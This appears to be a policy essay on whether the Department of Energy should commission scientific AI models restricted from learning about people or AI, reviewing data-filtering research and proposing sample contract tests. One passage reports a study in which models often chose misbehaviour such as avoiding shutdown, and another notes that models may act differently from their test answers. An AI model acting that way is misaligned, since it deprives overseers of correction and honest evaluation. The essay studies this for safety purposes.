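The Department of Energy already funds a project with a similar method. Sandia Lab News (2026) describes Agent Bayes, a model that will help scientists design experiments, compare models and test theories. Sandia's Tommie Catanach leads the work, and the lab presents the model as a research tool, not a safety measure.

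IFP comes closest to making a policy case for public scientific models. It wants the department to focus on areas where government adds something unique, such as basic science, classified research and the power grid. It thinks a new public model could be worthwhile if it was open, gave scientists experience with modern AI, or used the laboratories' special knowledge. A domain-restricted model could meet all of these criteria, but IFP doesn't ask for restriction. It also supports using AI to improve the department's operations, and much of that work would require knowledge of people.

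### What happens when developers filter training data

Several teams have tried removing a subject from a language model's training data, and the results are encouraging for narrow subjects. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats. Their program searched every document for words on a blocklist and kept the roughly 90 percent that contained few or none. A small AI classifier could then judge the rest. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

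The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of training. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

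In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to limit a model's medical knowledge but preserve its knowledge of biology by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

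Filtering individual tokens would matter for science because papers mention people in acknowledgments, introductions and asides, and a model can learn from such small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from the training data, which is closer to keeping a model from learning about itself. Their blocklist flagged about 9 percent of the main training data. They then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in situations where it could benefit from misbehavior, such as avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the bad option 45 percent of the time and the filtered one 31 percent. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered data reduced the rate to 9 percent. This is evidence against restriction as the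 best way to get good behavior, since adding material about AI improved the answers more than removing it did. However, a model can give good answers on a written test and still act differently.

Other researchers are looking for something stronger than filtering. *DETER* (2026) tests whether developers can use the filtered-out text to make it harder to teach a model the excluded subject later. It also cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works less well if it starts partway through training. An agency should therefore specify the data before training begins.

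These results may not carry over to knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Understanding people is probably more like a general tendency, since a model can learn it from nearly any story, argument or email. Removing all such text would also mean losing far more than 9 percent of the data.

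Restricting the training data could make the model worse at science. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) trained language models with under a billion parameters, leaving out one data source at a time, and measured how well they predicted text about code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out a broad collection of educational web pages hurt predictions most across these areas. The researchers think that web text acts as "glue" between subjects. Larger models might be less affected, but this result is a reason to expect a real loss.

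Developers can avoid the problem by training a model from scratch on only permitted data. HydraGNN's developers did this with data on atomic structures, but their model cannot process text. A public program would probably have to choose between a model that is clearly restricted and one that scientists can query in ordinary language.

### Objections

General models may do science better than domain-restricted ones. They can read the literature, write code and notice connections between fields, and their developers have far more money. This is a strong objection to building an AI that is restricted to science but works across many fields. It is a weaker objection for tasks such as predicting protein shapes or the forces between atoms, where specialized models already work well.

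Domain-restricted models are hard to compare fairly with general ones. NASA reports that INDUS-SDE, its small language model for scientific data, correctly guesses hidden words in scientific text 78.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent for ModernBERT, a general design. But NASA trained both on the same text and mainly changed which words it hid, so the result is not evidence that narrower data helps.

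A general AI agent could also use the restricted model as a tool, and the agent would supply all the knowledge about people that the model lacks. Restriction would then do little to make the combined system safer, though it would still help engineers who wanted a second opinion from a system that could not have tailored its answer to them.

Weapons work is another source of conflict. The Department of Energy (2026) says that teams from its civilian and weapons laboratories are building the core of the Genesis platform together. One of the White House's challenges uses AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of nuclear weapon components. Secrecy would keep outsiders from checking a restricted model in such a program. The restriction would also not make weapons work less dangerous, because a model that lacks information about people can still contain a great deal of information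 about explosives.

The Office of Science could run a separate civilian program and publish its data and tests. A purely civilian program might be safer, but it might also be harder to fund, because ECP's political support depended on the partnership with the weapons laboratories. It would also need its own rules against chemical and biological misuse.

Finally, no agency appears to have restriction as a goal. The Department of Energy says Genesis aims for faster discovery, stronger national security and energy innovation. Some of the work goes in the opposite direction, with one of the department's groups set to build "self-improving AI models", according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. Another Genesis challenge would train models on veterans' health records, which is a reasonable use of AI but not a restricted one.

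One program office could still buy a single restricted model, since $13 million to $57 million is a normal size for a research award. But the office might drop the restrictions whenever they conflict with performance. Even ASCI added its verification and validation program only after weapons scientists argued for it. Restricted AI would need similar advocates inside the agency, with a budget and the authority to reject a model.

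### A sample requirement

Suppose an agency wants a model that reads technical English and suggests alloys for fusion reactor walls. The agency could put these terms in the contract. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Permitted data | The contractor trains only on simulations, measurements and licensed technical text about materials. It removes passages about people or AI, including single sentences, and gives the agency the complete dataset. |
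| Forbidden sources | The contractor does not start from a general model's weights or use text that a general model wrote. |
| Useful performance | The agency measures 200 new alloys after training. At least 180 results fall within the model's stated 95 percent ranges, and the ranges are no wider than an agreed limit. |
| Forbidden capabilities | The model cannot predict what people believe or want, choose persuasive messages, or recognize descriptions of itself or its testing. |
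| Ignorance tests | For each forbidden capability, outside testers write 400 new two-choice questions. The model answers no more than 220 correctly, both with and without background information about people or AI in the prompt. |
| Relearning test | Testers train a copy on 300 million tokens of text about people and AI. It then answers no more than 240 of the 400 questions correctly. |
| Payment | The agency pays 20 percent after checking the data, 30 percent after a small trial model passes and 50 percent after the full model passes. |
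| Later changes | Any further training means repeating every test. |

The data clause requires a license because scientific publishers care about how AI developers use their papers. Their trade association, STM (2026), told the Department of Energy that training data includes copyrighted works and that developers should be open about what they use. Full disclosure to the agency would also let inspectors check the model by repeating parts of its training.

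The limit of 220 allows for luck. A model that guesses gets 200 of 400 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it would pass about 98 percent of the time. A model that is right 60 percent of the time would pass only about 2 percent of the time.

The questions would need careful design. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) finds that models can use shortcuts to answer the questions in several popular tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that test questions may have appeared in the training data, so the contract calls for new ones. The contract also tests knowledge of people separately from self-knowledge, because a good result on one would not establish the other. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) finds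 that modeling other minds and claiming to have a mind are separable.

A model might also fail a question because it does not understand the wording. Testers could check this with pairs of questions. In one, Anna puts a sample in a drawer, somebody moves it while she is out, and the model is asked where she will look for it. In the other, a camera photographs the sample before somebody moves it, and the model is asked where the sample is in the photograph. A model that gets only the camera question right understands the wording but not what Anna believes. A capable model may get both right, because the logic is nearly the same. In that case, it might be impossible to build a model that reads English and reasons well about science but does not understand people.

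The relearning test is also hard to pass. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that further training can reliably improve theory of mind, and the 300-million-token figure comes from O'Brien and colleagues' work on biology, a much narrower subject. The trial model would show whether the requirement was realistic before the agency paid for the full model. If it were the size of Tice and colleagues' models, it would need about $60,000 of computing at $3 an hour. If the trial failed, the agency could fall back on a model that accepts only atomic structures and numbers.
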